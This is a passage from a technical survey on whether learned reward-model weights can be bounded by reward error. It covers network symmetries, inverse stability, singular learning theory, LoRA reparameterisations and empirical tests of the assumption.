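Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that these directions make up 1/(2H) of the weights in an attention layer with H heads, or half if there is only one head. For a layer of width 768 with 12 heads, this is about 98,000 of 2.4 million weights, or 4%. More heads therefore leave fewer weights undetermined, but even one such direction is enough to make m zero.

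Newer designs also reduce the number without eliminating it. Many language models represent word order with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions in the text. A transformation preserves the scores only if it is compatible with these rotations. According to Morrow's analysis, this cuts the query–key directions from D² to D for a head of width D, or from 4,096 to 64 in the example. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that the freedom between values and outputs remains, but that query heads sharing one set of keys and values must also share one value transformation. With 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, there are 8 independent transformations instead of 32.

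Two other papers indicate how many symmetries remain. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 663,552 ways to rearrange the internal coordinates of an attention layer with two heads of width four, not counting continuous changes. *ARO* (2026) describes a continuous symmetry that spans all layers. A transformer passes information between layers in a vector called the residual stream. With a common type of normalisation, the whole stream can be rotated if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. For a stream of width 4,096, this gives about 8.4 million directions.

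| Change that preserves the rewards | Continuous? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | Yes | 1 direction per unit |
| Changing an inactive ReLU unit | Yes | All of the unit's weights |
| Swapping hidden units | No | 3.6 million orders for 10 units |
| Flipping signs around tanh units | No | 1,024 combinations for 10 units |
| Transforming queries and keys | Yes | 4,096 directions for a head of width 64, or 64 with rotary embeddings |
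| Transforming values and outputs | Yes | 4,096 directions for a head of width 64 |
| Rotating the residual stream | Yes | 8.4 million directions for width 4,096 |

These equivalences are exact in theory and nearly exact on real computers. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) cites work by Wang and Wang that characterises the symmetries of standard transformers, including those with rotary embeddings, and finds that the transformations preserve outputs to machine precision. The lower bound therefore fails both globally and locally for a reward model whose layers are all trainable.

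### Matching to the nearest equivalent weights

A natural fix is to measure the distance from the learned weights to the nearest weight vector that gives the true reward, rather than to one particular true weight vector. The exact duplicates (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are then no longer a problem, because both give relu(x) and so are at distance zero.

The lower bound still fails when parameter distance is measured to the nearest weights that give the true reward. Suppose the true reward is zero and the model is a·relu(bx) with a = b = δ, where δ is a small positive number. The model's rewards at x = 1 and x = 0 differ by δ², so the reward distance is δ². But a·relu(bx) is zero for all x only if a or b is zero, and the nearest such weights are δ away. The reward distance is therefore δ times the parameter distance, and because δ can be arbitrarily small, no positive constant satisfies the lower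 bound.

| δ | Reward distance | Distance to nearest weights that give zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The ratio of reward distance to weight distance approaches zero as δ shrinks, so no positive m satisfies the lower bound. The weight distance δ is the square root of the reward distance δ², so the weight distance can't be bounded by a constant times the reward distance raised to any power above 1/2. For instance, an exponent of 1 would require δ ≤ sδ² for some fixed s, which is false whenever 0 < δ < 1/s.

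The square root greatly increases the number of comparisons needed to learn precise weights. Reward errors typically shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so making the weights ten times more accurate takes 10,000 times as many comparisons, instead of 100 times as many under the lower bound.

This failure occurs where a unit contributes nothing. Near (1, 1), by contrast, changing the reward from relu(x) to 1.01·relu(x) requires moving the weights by only about 0.007, so the ratio is about 1.4. But networks often have more units than the true reward needs, so at the weights that give the true reward, some units may be zero, redundant or cancelled out by others. Avoiding ReLU doesn't help. The tanh network a·tanh(bx) has the same square-root problem, even though tanh units can't be rescaled, because with a = b = δ it is approximately δ²x for small δ.

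Allowing *both* networks to switch to equivalent weights would hide the problem. The weights (0, 1) give the zero function and (δ², 1) give δ²·relu(x), and these two weight vectors are only δ² apart. But a proof about training has to start from the weights that training found, which might be (δ, δ).

### Inverse stability

In *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs identify further problems and prove that a square-root bound holds once these are excluded. Inverse stability at a given weight vector requires that every function close to the one it produces can be produced by some weights close to that vector. They mostly consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, and measure weight distance by the largest difference in any single weight.

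Their first counterexample adapts one from *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*. For inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, let

g_k(x) = k·relu(kx₁) − k·relu(kx₁ − x₂/k²).

The two terms nearly cancel, so g_k stays within 1/k of zero. But in a thin strip where only one unit is active, the slope of g_k reaches k². A network with two hidden units needs a weight of at least about 0.7k to produce that slope. For k = 100, the function is within 0.01 of zero, yet every weight vector that produces it contains a weight of at least 70. The same paper proves that this kind of failure occurs for a wide class of activation functions, and that the weights can grow without limit while the functions converge to zero.

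Capping the weights excludes that example. Berner and colleagues instead change the distance between functions, so that it measures the largest difference in slope with respect to the *inputs*. Under this distance, g_k is far from zero. They then find four ways in which inverse stability can still fail:

- **Unbalanced weights.** A unit with output weight 0 and input weights (0.5, 0) gives zero. The function 0.01·relu(x₂) has almost the same slopes, but its input weights must point in the direction (0, 1), so they are at least 0.5 away. With input weights (k, 0) and an output weight of 1/k², the distance is at least k even though the unit isn't quite inactive.
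- **Redundant units.** Two units that each compute relu(x₁) add up to 2·relu(x₁). Adding 0.01·relu(x₂) requires turning one of the units to face a new direction, which changes some weight by at least 1.
- **Opposite units in one network.** Since relu(t) − relu(−t) = t, pairs of opposite units can combine into linear functions that cancel. For example, six units with directions ±(1, −½), ±(−1, −½) and ±(0, 1) can add up to zero although none of them is inactive. As before, adding a small term in a new direction requires a large change to one of the units.
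- **Opposite units in two networks.** Reversing the input weights of every unit can change the function by only a linear term. Berner and colleagues construct two three-unit networks whose slopes differ by exactly 3, but whose weights are at least k apart for any chosen k.

A cap on the weights doesn't exclude the examples with a zero output weight, redundant units or cancelling units, because they all involve weights of ordinary size.

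#### The restrictions and the square root

Three restrictions on the weights exclude all four failures:

1. Each unit is balanced, so that its largest input weight and its largest output weight have the same size.
2. No two units have input weights in the same direction.
3. The last two input weights of every unit are positive, so that no two units can point in opposite directions.

The first two restrictions don't reduce the set of functions that the network can represent. Rescaling balances any unit, and one unit can replace two that point in the same direction. The third excludes some functions, but adding one hidden unit and two constant inputs, 1 and −1, recovers them. For example, a bias of −2 becomes a weight of 1 on the input 1 and a weight of 3 on the input −1.

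On this restricted set, Berner and colleagues prove that if the slopes of two networks differ by at most r, the second network's function can be produced by weights that are each within 4√r of the first network's. If r = 0.01, no weight has to change by more than 0.4, and if r = 0.0001, none has to change by more than 0.04. The constant 4 doesn't depend on the number of units, but converting to Euclidean distance can multiply the bound by the square root of the number of weights. With 10,000 weights, a limit of 0.04 on each becomes a limit of 4 on the whole vector.

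The proof compares the kinks in the two functions. A unit with input weights a and output weight c creates a kink along the boundary where a·x = 0, and crossing it changes the slope by ca. If the slopes of two networks are always within r of each other, these jumps differ by at most 2r, and a jump with no counterpart in the other network is at most 2r. The products of input and output weights therefore agree to within 2r. In a balanced unit, the size of each factor is the square root of the size of the product, so errors of size r in the products can become errors of size √r in the weights. The example with a = b = δ has the same square root, so the exponent ½ can't be improved.

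Berner and colleagues wanted to understand training rather than to recover true weights. On their restricted set, if a weight vector has the lowest loss within a radius of 0.4, its function has the lowest loss among all the network's functions whose slopes are within 0.4²/16 = 0.01 of its own. Without inverse stability, training can get stuck at weights where no small change lowers the loss, even though almost identical functions have a lower loss.

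One obstacle to applying the result directly to reward models is how it measures the distance between functions. Preference data limit the root-mean-square error in reward differences, but g_k shows that two functions can have almost equal values and very different slopes. Berner and colleagues prove a square-root bound for the largest difference in values, but only if the direction of every unit's input weights is fixed in advance. The network is then a linear model in fixed features, with each coefficient written as a product of two weights.

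The other obstacle is depth, since the theorem covers only one hidden layer and Berner and colleagues leave open the case of deeper networks. Each ReLU unit outputs zero for all negative inputs, so later layers receive no information about how those inputs differ. This creates new ways for different weights to produce similar functions.

#### Later results

*On bounds for norms of reparameterized ReLU artificial neural network parameters* (2022) proves that networks with one hidden ReLU layer are not inverse stable under Hölder or Sobolev–Slobodeckij norms, which are standard measures of smoothness that are weaker than a limit on the slope. Let L be the Lipschitz norm of a network's function, which measures both its values and its steepest slope. The paper proves that some choice of weights produces the same function and has size at most a constant times L^(1/2) + L, but that a bound proportional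 to L alone is impossible. For L = 0.0001, the sum is 0.0101, almost all of it from the square root.

Other research identifies all the symmetries of particular networks. Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, two tanh networks with the same function can differ only by swaps and sign flips. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, rescaling and swaps are the only symmetries if no two units have their kinks in the same place. These identifiability theorems describe when two sets of weights give exactly the same function, but they provide no bound for functions that are merely close. Their conditions also exclude the zero and redundant units that cause the square root.

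### More weights than comparisons

A reward model can have no symmetries at all and still violate the lower bound on its training data. Let z₁, …, z_n be the gradients of the n reward differences with respect to the p weights. *Margin Adaptive DPO* measures errors with the empirical gradient covariance,

Σ̂ = (z₁z₁ᵀ + … + z_nz_nᵀ)/n.

Each term of this sum has rank at most 1, so Σ̂ has rank at most n. If p is larger than n, Σ̂ has at least p − n zero eigenvalues. When the weights move a distance t along one of the corresponding eigenvectors, the ratio of the change in reward differences to t approaches zero as t shrinks. The local lower bound on the compared pairs therefore fails at every weight vector in the interior of W.

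With 7 billion trainable weights and 300,000 comparisons, at least 6,999,700,000 eigenvalues are zero. Developers often train a much smaller set of added weights instead, but with 20 million of those, at least 19.7 million eigenvalues are still zero. Training for more rounds on the same comparisons doesn't help, because it adds no new directions.

This argument uses gradients, so it describes only small changes to the weights. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology extends it to large ones. By this theorem, any continuous function that assigns n numbers to each point of an n-dimensional sphere gives the same n numbers at some pair of opposite points. If p is greater than n, every ball of radius r in weight space contains an n-dimensional sphere of radius r. Applying the theorem to the n reward differences shows that the ball contains two weight vectors, 2r apart, that give exactly the same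 reward difference for every comparison. This holds for any reward model whose rewards are continuous in the weights.

For example, suppose the reward is w₁x + w₂x² and the only comparison is between x = 1 and x = 0. The reward difference is w₁ + w₂, which equals 1 for both the weights (1, 0) and the weights (0, 1). Comparing x = 2 with x = 0 would distinguish them, because their rewards at x = 2 are 2 and 4. More data can therefore solve this problem, but a network's symmetries make its weights impossible to determine from any number of comparisons.

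*Margin Adaptive DPO* handles the zero eigenvalues by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ̂, as Zhu and colleagues do for linear rewards. As in their work, the error bound then has an extra term that depends on the size of this multiple and on the maximum length allowed for the weight vector.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes how models with such degenerate weights learn. A statistical model is *regular* if its weights are identifiable and its Fisher information matrix has no zero eigenvalues, and *singular* otherwise. For the Bradley–Terry model, the Fisher information is the gradient covariance with each comparison weighted by the slope of the sigmoid. This slope is always positive, so the Fisher information and the gradient covariance have the same zero directions. A smooth reward model with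 bounded rewards is therefore regular if it satisfies the lower bound on the comparison distribution, but most neural networks are singular.

The usual formula for the uncertainty in learned weights inverts the Fisher information matrix, which is impossible if an eigenvalue is zero. Watanabe's theory instead uses the volume of weights that give nearly the right predictions. Suppose the true reward is zero and the weights a and b both lie between 0 and 1. In the one-unit network, the reward difference ab is at most 0.01 for 5.6% of the possible weights. In a linear model with two uncorrelated features of variance 1, the reward distance √(a² + b²) is at most 0.01 for only 0.008% of them. Lowering the limit to 0.001 divides the first share by about 7 and the second by 100.

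In the theory, a number λ, called the learning coefficient, describes how this volume shrinks. If predictions are off by a KL divergence of at most ε, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. A regular model with p weights has λ = p/2, so the linear model above has λ = 1. The one-unit network has λ = ½ because all the weights along a curve or a pair of lines give the right rewards.

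For a Bayesian learner, which averages over all weights in proportion to how well they explain the data, the expected KL divergence of the predictions from the truth is about λ/n. With 1,000 comparisons, this is about 0.001 for the linear model and 0.0005 for the one-unit network. So the network can predict choices better than a regular model with the same number of weights, even though its weights are undetermined.

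### Evidence from trained models

Showing empirically that m is small requires pairs of networks whose weights are far apart but whose rewards are close. Separate training runs are a natural source of such pairs. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments in which curves of low loss through weight space connected independently trained networks. In other experiments, removing swaps and rescalings lowered the loss along the straight line between two networks, which suggests that symmetries account for part of the distance between them. But the function can change along a path even if the loss stays low, so these results don't provide a value for m.

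Training can also move the weights in directions that have no effect on the function. The gradient of the loss is always perpendicular to such a direction, but the steps of optimisers such as Adam need not be, because they rescale each weight's gradient separately. At weights of (2, 1), the one-unit network has a gradient proportional to (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the direction (2, −1) that leaves the function unchanged. Adam's first step gives both entries the same size, so it is proportional to (1, 1), which is not perpendicular to (2, −1). Morrow observed such movement when training small transformers.

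The most direct evidence on random seeds in reward models is harder to interpret. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, all based on Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google. The models gave noticeably different scores to the same response, with variances between 3 and 14 (standard deviations of about 1.7 to 3.7).

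Likely causes of this variation are random differences between short training runs and directions that the comparisons cover poorly. The symmetries of a neural network can't be the cause, because Banerjee and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a linear head. A shortage of comparisons doesn't explain the variation either, because such a head has about 2,000 weights and a typical preference dataset has hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

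Banerjee and colleagues compared absolute scores, which include a constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined, so some of the variation may reflect differences in that constant rather than disagreement about preferences.

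## Can a restricted version hold for a neural reward model?

A neural reward model can satisfy both bounds inside a small ball around one weight vector if every small change to the weights has a first-order effect on some comparison. Large reward models usually fail this condition because they have continuous symmetries and more weights than comparisons. Developers can meet it by removing the symmetries or training fewer weights, but these restrictions usually rule out some reward functions that the full network can represent.

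### A ball around one weight vector

Let D be the root-mean-square gap between two models' reward differences on the compared pairs. The derivative at w₀ is the linear map that turns a small change in the weights into a change in these reward differences. Its smallest singular value, m₀, is the smallest root-mean-square change in the reward differences that it produces per unit of weight change, and equals the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance at w₀. Suppose the derivative changes at a rate of at most b, so that within a radius r of w₀ it differs from its value at w₀ by at most br.

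Take any two weight vectors w and w' in this ball. The straight line between them stays inside the ball. If the derivative were the same everywhere as at w₀, moving along the line would change the reward differences by at least m₀‖w − w'‖. The variation in the derivative can cancel at most br‖w − w'‖ of that change, so

D(R_w, R_w') ≥ (m₀ − br)‖w − w'‖.

With m₀ = 0.1, b = 1 and r = 0.05, the lower constant is 0.05. It falls to zero at r = m₀/b = 0.1, where the guarantee no longer holds. If one of the two weight vectors is w₀ itself, the derivative deviates half as much on average along the line between them, so the constant rises to m₀ − br/2, or 0.075.

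Neither constant can be improved in general. For example, a model with one weight and a single comparison can have a reward difference of 0.1w + w²/2. The slope is 0.1 at w = 0 and changes at rate 1, so it reaches zero at w = −0.1. The reward difference is the same at w = −0.2 as at w = 0.

The derivative of a ReLU network jumps when a unit switches on, so its root-mean-square change typically grows like √r instead of r. The same argument works, but only on a smaller ball. If m₀ = 0.1 and the change is at most √r, the radius must be below 0.01.

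The ball is tiny for large models. The eigenvalue sum that limited m to 1/64 for a head with 4,096 weights also limits m₀ to at most 0.000012 for a model with 7 billion weights, if the gradients have a root-mean-square length of 1. With b = 1, the radius is also at most 0.000012, which allows an average change of about 10⁻¹⁰ per weight. A common 16-bit number format stores weights near 0.01 in steps of about 0.00006, so rounding alone would move the weights out of the ball.

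Making a network wider can reduce b. In the usual theory of very wide networks, b shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width, so a width of 10,000 might give b = 0.01 and, for m₀ = 0.1, a radius of 10. But extra width also adds weights, and once there are more weights than recorded comparisons, m₀ is zero on those comparisons. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) approximates a neural reward function by its linearisation at the random initial weights, and proves that the reward is Lipschitz in the weights, which is only the upper bound of the bi-Lipschitz condition.

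For tanh networks, *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) proves a local lower bound that uses the outputs at a finite set of inputs. Near a suitable weight vector, the distance between two networks' weights is at most a constant times the largest difference between their outputs at those inputs. Together with the upper bound, this limits how much their outputs can differ throughout a bounded region. For example, if the two constants are 50 and 4, two networks near that weight vector whose outputs agree to within 0.001 at the chosen inputs have weights within 0.05 of each other and outputs within 0.2 throughout the region. Both constants depend on the weight vector.

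### An error bound that depends on the smallest eigenvalue

Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026 in the journal's record, March 2025 in the paper's page header), apply a local argument of this kind to preference data. They assume that the true weights w* lie in a ball of radius B around zero. They also bound the size of the reward, its gradient and its second derivatives with respect to the weights, and how fast those second derivatives change.

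All of these caps are upper bounds. The lower bound comes from a separate condition on α, the smallest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance at w* on the recorded comparisons. The m₀ of the previous argument is √α. If α is positive, B is small enough and n is large enough, their Theorem 1 bounds the error in the weights by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√n.

Let x be the length of the error ŵ − w*, measured in the norm weighted by the gradient covariance. The proof shows that

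a₂x² − a₁x + a₀ ≥ 0.

Here a₀ shrinks as 1/√n, a₁ approaches the smallest slope of the sigmoid, and a₂ grows with the curvature of the reward function and as α gets smaller. If a₀ = 0.0036, a₁ = 0.2 and a₂ = 1, the inequality holds when x is at most 0.02 or at least 0.18. The cap on B rules out the second possibility by making the whole weight set too small to contain such a large error. With 100 times as much data, the limit of 0.02 falls to 0.0018. (The printed proof omits a factor of ½ from a Taylor expansion, which roughly doubles the error bound but doesn't affect the rest of the argument.)

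The paper also bounds how much reward the final policy loses. The loss is at most twice the largest gradient times the weighted error, divided by √α. If the largest gradient is 1, α = 0.01 and the weighted error is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.4. Dividing by √α is the same step as dividing by m in the transfer argument.

#### Why the bound is empty at α = 0

If α = 0, some change to the weights has no first-order effect on any recorded comparison, and a₁ is no longer positive. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear reward on four responses. Only the fourth response has a third feature, and it appears in no comparison. The true weights are (0.1, −0.1, 1), which give the fourth response a reward of 1 and every other response a reward of at most 0. The data place no limit on the third weight, so a pessimistic algorithm avoids the fourth response and loses 1 in reward.

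They conclude that any discussion of error bounds is meaningless when α = 0, including the linear bound of Zhu and colleagues. This goes too far, because the linear bound stays valid. Zhu and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector, which limits how much the undetermined weight can add to their error measure. With a cap of 1 and a regularisation constant of 0.0001, it adds about 0.01, up to a constant factor. However, the bound can't show that the third weight is accurate.

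#### The contrast with Zhu and colleagues' nonlinear bound

Zhu and colleagues also have a bound for nonlinear rewards, which doesn't require α to be positive but doesn't vanish with more data. Let g be the largest gradient of the reward, h its largest second derivative, and s the smallest slope of the sigmoid. Leaving out regularisation, the squared error is at most a constant times

(d + log(1/δ))/(s²n) + (h/s + ghB)B².

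The second term doesn't depend on n. With g = B = 1, h = 0.1 and s = 0.2, it equals 0.6, so the bound on the error never falls below 0.77 times the square root of the constant. For a linear reward, h is zero and the term disappears. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to obtain a vanishing bound when h is positive.

The extra term comes from the curvature of the training loss, which has two parts. The first is the gradient covariance weighted by the sigmoid's slope, which helps determine the weights. The second multiplies the second derivative of each reward difference by the noise in the person's choice. Zhu and colleagues allow for the largest value this second part could take. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the noise averages to zero at the true weights, so the second part shrinks as 1/√n at those weights and grows only in proportion to the distance from them. This makes their bound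 vanish, but it requires the conditions on α and B.

#### The limit on the weight set

The limit on B is severe. If there are 84 weights, every cap on the gradient and higher derivatives is 1, s = 0.2 and α = 0.01, the theorem requires B to be below about 0.000004, and its guarantee (at 95% confidence) applies only with about 8 × 10¹⁶ comparisons or more.

For an ordinary fully connected network with a hidden layer, no B satisfies the condition. When all the weights are zero, the gradient of every reward difference is zero. Within the ball, the gradient is therefore at most 2hB, and by assumption it is also at most 2g. Multiplying these bounds shows that the mean squared gradient is at most 4ghB. Since α can't exceed the mean squared gradient, α ≤ 4ghB. But the theorem's condition implies B < α/(16gh), so B < B/4, which is impossible.

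The obvious fix is to centre the ball elsewhere, such as at the initial weights. The proof still works because it uses only the ball's diameter. But the result is another version of the local bound, and in the example above, the true weights must lie within a few millionths of the chosen centre.

### The HalfCheetah experiment

Chen and colleagues use their theory to choose comparisons. The true weights are unknown, so they prove a second theorem that uses the gradient covariance at the *learned* weights. Their algorithm trains a model, looks for comparisons that raise the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, and trains again.

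They tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward, minus a small cost for effort. The reward model had 84 weights, which matches a network with 40 inputs and two hidden units. They generated 10,000 preferences from the simulator's own reward, trained on 100 of them, and then added 50 more comparisons, chosen either at random or by the algorithm:

| Training data | Accuracy on all preferences | Pearson correlation with true reward | Spearman correlation with true reward |
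|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 comparisons | 73.39% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 50 more at random | 77.43% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 50 more by the algorithm | 96.43% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A policy trained on the algorithm's reward model also came closer to the performance of one trained on the true reward. This is a large gain from 50 comparisons, but the paper reports only one number per method and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated runs. The algorithm may also have picked pairs with unusually large gradients, which could be informative whether or not they cover a neglected direction. Choosing the 50 pairs with the largest gradients would test this explanation.

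The experiment doesn't measure error in the weights, because the true reward is the simulator's formula and has no weight vector to compare with the learned one. The paper does measure weight error in two toy problems with two weights each, where its methods reduced the error at small sample sizes.

The theorem doesn't cover the HalfCheetah network either. If its hidden units are ReLUs, rescaling them makes α zero. If they are smooth, the argument about B rules the theorem out unless the ball has a different centre. The method can still be useful, since informative comparisons can improve predictions even without a guarantee about the weights.

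The results provide very little evidence about reward models with billions of weights. The HalfCheetah model began with 1.2 comparisons per weight, whereas a model with 7 billion weights and 300,000 comparisons has 0.00004. At that ratio, billions of the matrix's eigenvalues are zero, and one more comparison can make at most one of them positive. The smallest eigenvalue therefore stays at zero whichever pair the algorithm picks, so all the candidate pairs tie. The matrix would also have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, compared with 7,056 for HalfCheetah. Chen and colleagues list an effective approximation to the smallest eigenvalue as an open problem.

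### Removing the symmetries

For the local version, only the continuous symmetries matter, a distinction that *Local Identifiability of Networks with Nonlinear Node Dynamics* (2024) also draws.

We can remove a continuous symmetry by describing the network with quantities that the symmetry leaves unchanged. In the network c·relu(ax) with a positive, rescaling changes a and c but not their product. If we treat the product u = ac as the weight, the reward is u·relu(x), and the distance between two rewards is proportional to the difference in u. We still can't determine a and c individually, but the reward depends only on their product.

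With several inputs, a ReLU unit also has a direction, so we can write the unit as c·relu(v·x), where v has length 1 and c is the unit's size. Fixing the length of v removes the rescaling, but the lower bound still fails as c approaches zero. If c = 0.01, turning v through a right angle moves the weights by about 1.4 but changes the reward by at most 0.01 for inputs of length up to 1. Two units that point in nearly the same direction cause a similar problem.

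The set W therefore needs a minimum size for each unit and a minimum angle between units. These conditions make a Lipschitz lower bound possible, but they also prevent the network from switching off units it doesn't need. The developer would have to know how many units the true reward uses, which is unrealistic when the true reward comes from people.

The balanced weights in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks* allow small units but give only a square-root bound. A minimum unit size would improve this bound too. If a unit's input and output weights have equal size and their product is always at least 0.25, an error of 0.01 in the product changes each weight by at most 0.01. If the product can be zero, the same error can change each weight by 0.1.

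Adding a normalisation layer often creates a new symmetry, because the layer rescales the activations that pass through it. For example, the reward (w·x)/‖w‖ is the same for w = (1, 0) and w = (10, 0). Normalising the weights so that ‖w‖ = 1, by contrast, removes this symmetry without losing any reward functions.

#### Results for deeper networks

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) reports that stability results for deep ReLU networks were still largely missing at the time. It describes inverse stability as necessary for any algorithm to reliably recover a network's weights from its function.

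*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) has since proved that, for many architectures, there is an open set of weights that the function determines up to swaps and rescalings. The proof also shows that the function's derivative has full rank on such a set once these symmetries are removed. If D covers enough inputs, the lower bound then holds in some ball around each of these weight vectors, by the local argument above. But full rank only guarantees that the smallest singular value is nonzero, and it could still be as small as 10⁻⁹.

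*Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* extends local bounds to global ones using the two-step argument introduced earlier, for networks that are identifiable up to their symmetries on a suitable bounded set. This requires excluding weights where the derivative loses rank, such as those with an inactive or duplicated unit.

Such weights are hard to avoid when the true reward is simple. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) uses a condition that any function close to a constant must have weights close to weights that represent that constant. Linear and logistic models satisfy this condition, but neural networks don't, because their units can be inactive.

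### Training fewer weights

Freezing most of the network removes symmetries that involve both frozen and trained weights. If the network c·relu(ax) starts at a = c = 1 and the developer trains only c, the reward is linear in c and the lower bound holds. Training only the final linear head of a large model applies the same idea.

The developer can also train a few combinations of weights. *GPart* (Mandica, Brzozowski and colleagues, 2026) divides all the adapted weights into random groups and trains one number per group. Each weight in a group of k moves by that number divided by √k. For a group of four, changing the number by 0.2 moves each weight by 0.1, so the group moves a total distance of √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. The distance between two settings of the trained numbers therefore equals the distance between the resulting network weights.

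This result covers only the step from trained numbers to network weights, and the step from weights to rewards can still fail. In the one-unit network, if a and c increase together with the trained number t, the reward is (1 + t/√2)²·relu(x), which has a slope of about 1.4 in t at t = 0 when x = 1. If c decreases as a increases, the reward is (1 − t²/2)·relu(x), which has a slope of zero at t = 0. In both cases, the distance between two values of t equals the distance between the corresponding weights, but only the first reward has a local lower bound at t = 0.

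A randomly chosen set of parameter combinations will usually avoid the directions that leave the rewards unchanged, if there are enough varied comparisons. However, the restricted model may be unable to represent the true reward, as can also happen with frozen features.

Freezing everything but the head can greatly reduce performance. In Mandica and colleagues' tests of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, training only the head gave 84.3% accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences, compared with 94.3% for training every weight. On a task that asks how similar two sentences are, the correlation with human ratings was 0.66 for the head alone and about 0.91 for full training. GPart matched or beat existing methods with similarly few trained weights, so training combinations of weights can lose less performance than training only the head. These results show how much flexibility a network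 can lose when most of it is frozen, though the tasks are not reward modelling.

### Low-rank adapters

Most developers who train a small number of weights use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze a weight matrix and add a trainable matrix BA to it, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, they train 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million.

The factors bring back a continuous symmetry. As *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) emphasises, for any invertible r-by-r matrix G,

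BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A),

so each adapter corresponds to a whole class of factor pairs. With r = 1, multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the adapter unchanged. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts r² wasted directions per matrix. In the example this is only 256 of the 131,072 weights, or 0.2%, but m is still zero.

The problem is worse at the start of training. Developers normally set B to zero so that the adapter initially has no effect. At that point, changing A, which holds half of the 131,072 weights, does not change the reward. If the true adjustment has a lower rank than r, some of the adapter's weights remain undetermined in the same way at the end of training.

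There are several ways to remove the ambiguity:

- **Use the product as the weight.** According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), this is the most direct way to avoid the symmetry. Training the full product would lose the saving in memory, but a proof or a test can measure the distance between two products without changing how training works.
- **Treat equivalent factor pairs as one point.** *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that adjusts each training step so that it respects this equivalence. The underlying theory needs factors of full rank, so it excludes the usual starting point, B = 0.
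- **Choose one representative.** *PRISM* (2026) does this for small updates, by taking the smallest change in the factors that produces a given change in the product. At B = A = 1, raising the product by 0.1 requires a change of length 0.1 if only B moves, but about 0.07 if both factors move equally.
- **Freeze A and train only B.** If the rows of A are perpendicular and have length 1, the distance between two adapters equals the distance between their B matrices. The adapter can then respond only to the r combinations of inputs that A picks out.

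All four remove the symmetry within an adapter, but symmetries of the original network can survive. For example, if the developer adapts both the query and key matrices of an attention layer, the query–key transformations described earlier still leave the attention scores unchanged. If such a transformation differs from the identity by a matrix of rank 1, the changes to both sets of weights also have rank 1, so even the smallest adapters can make them. With rotary embeddings, rank-2 adapters are enough. Adapting queries and values while freezing keys and outputs avoids this, because the compensating changes would have to be made in the frozen matrices.

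### Testing the assumption on a trained model

No finite test can prove a global lower bound for a neural network, but several tests can show that m is small or that the assumption fails.

#### The gradient-covariance spectrum

The local test computes the gradient of the reward difference for each of many held-out pairs, builds the gradient covariance, and finds its smallest eigenvalue, whose square root estimates m₀. Repeating the calculation at nearby weights indicates how quickly the lower bound weakens with distance from the original weights. The pairs don't need human labels, because the gradient depends only on the responses and the model.

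The number of pairs should be much larger than the number of trained weights. Suppose there are 84 weights, the true eigenvalues are all 1, and the gradients behave like independent random noise. Random-matrix theory then predicts roughly the following:

| Held-out pairs | Smallest measured eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 |
| 150 | 0.06 |
| 840 | 0.47 |
| 8,400 | 0.81 |

With 100 pairs, the test would make a perfectly conditioned model look badly conditioned. Getting within 20% of the right answer would take about 100 pairs per weight, or 2 billion pairs for an adapter with 20 million weights. With fewer pairs than weights, the smallest eigenvalue is always zero, so the test can show only how quickly the other eigenvalues fall.

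Two distant weight vectors can give nearly the same rewards even if the spectrum is good at every weight vector, as in the earlier example of rewards arranged in a circle.

#### A search for distant weights with equal rewards

A developer can test the global bound by looking for weights far from w that give nearly the same rewards as w on held-out pairs. Any such weights give an upper limit on m. For example, if they are at distance 5 from w and the reward distance is 0.01, m is at most 0.002.

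The search should begin with the known symmetries, because swapping two hidden units takes only a few lines of code and shows that m is zero on the unrestricted weight set. To test a restricted version, the developer can train a second model from a different starting point to imitate the first one's scores, apply the same restrictions to both, and measure the distance that remains between their weights.

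Comparing the two models on new kinds of responses also helps. If they agree there too, the difference in weights may be harmless. If they agree only on pairs like those in training, the training data do not determine something that matters for transfer. Finding no distant weights is weak evidence that the bound holds, since the search may have missed them.

#### Recovery of a planted reward

In the most direct test, the developer picks a weight vector w*, generates choices from R_(w*) with the Bradley–Terry model, and trains a new model on these choices, starting from unrelated weights. The developer then measures the distance from the learned weights to w* after removing symmetries.

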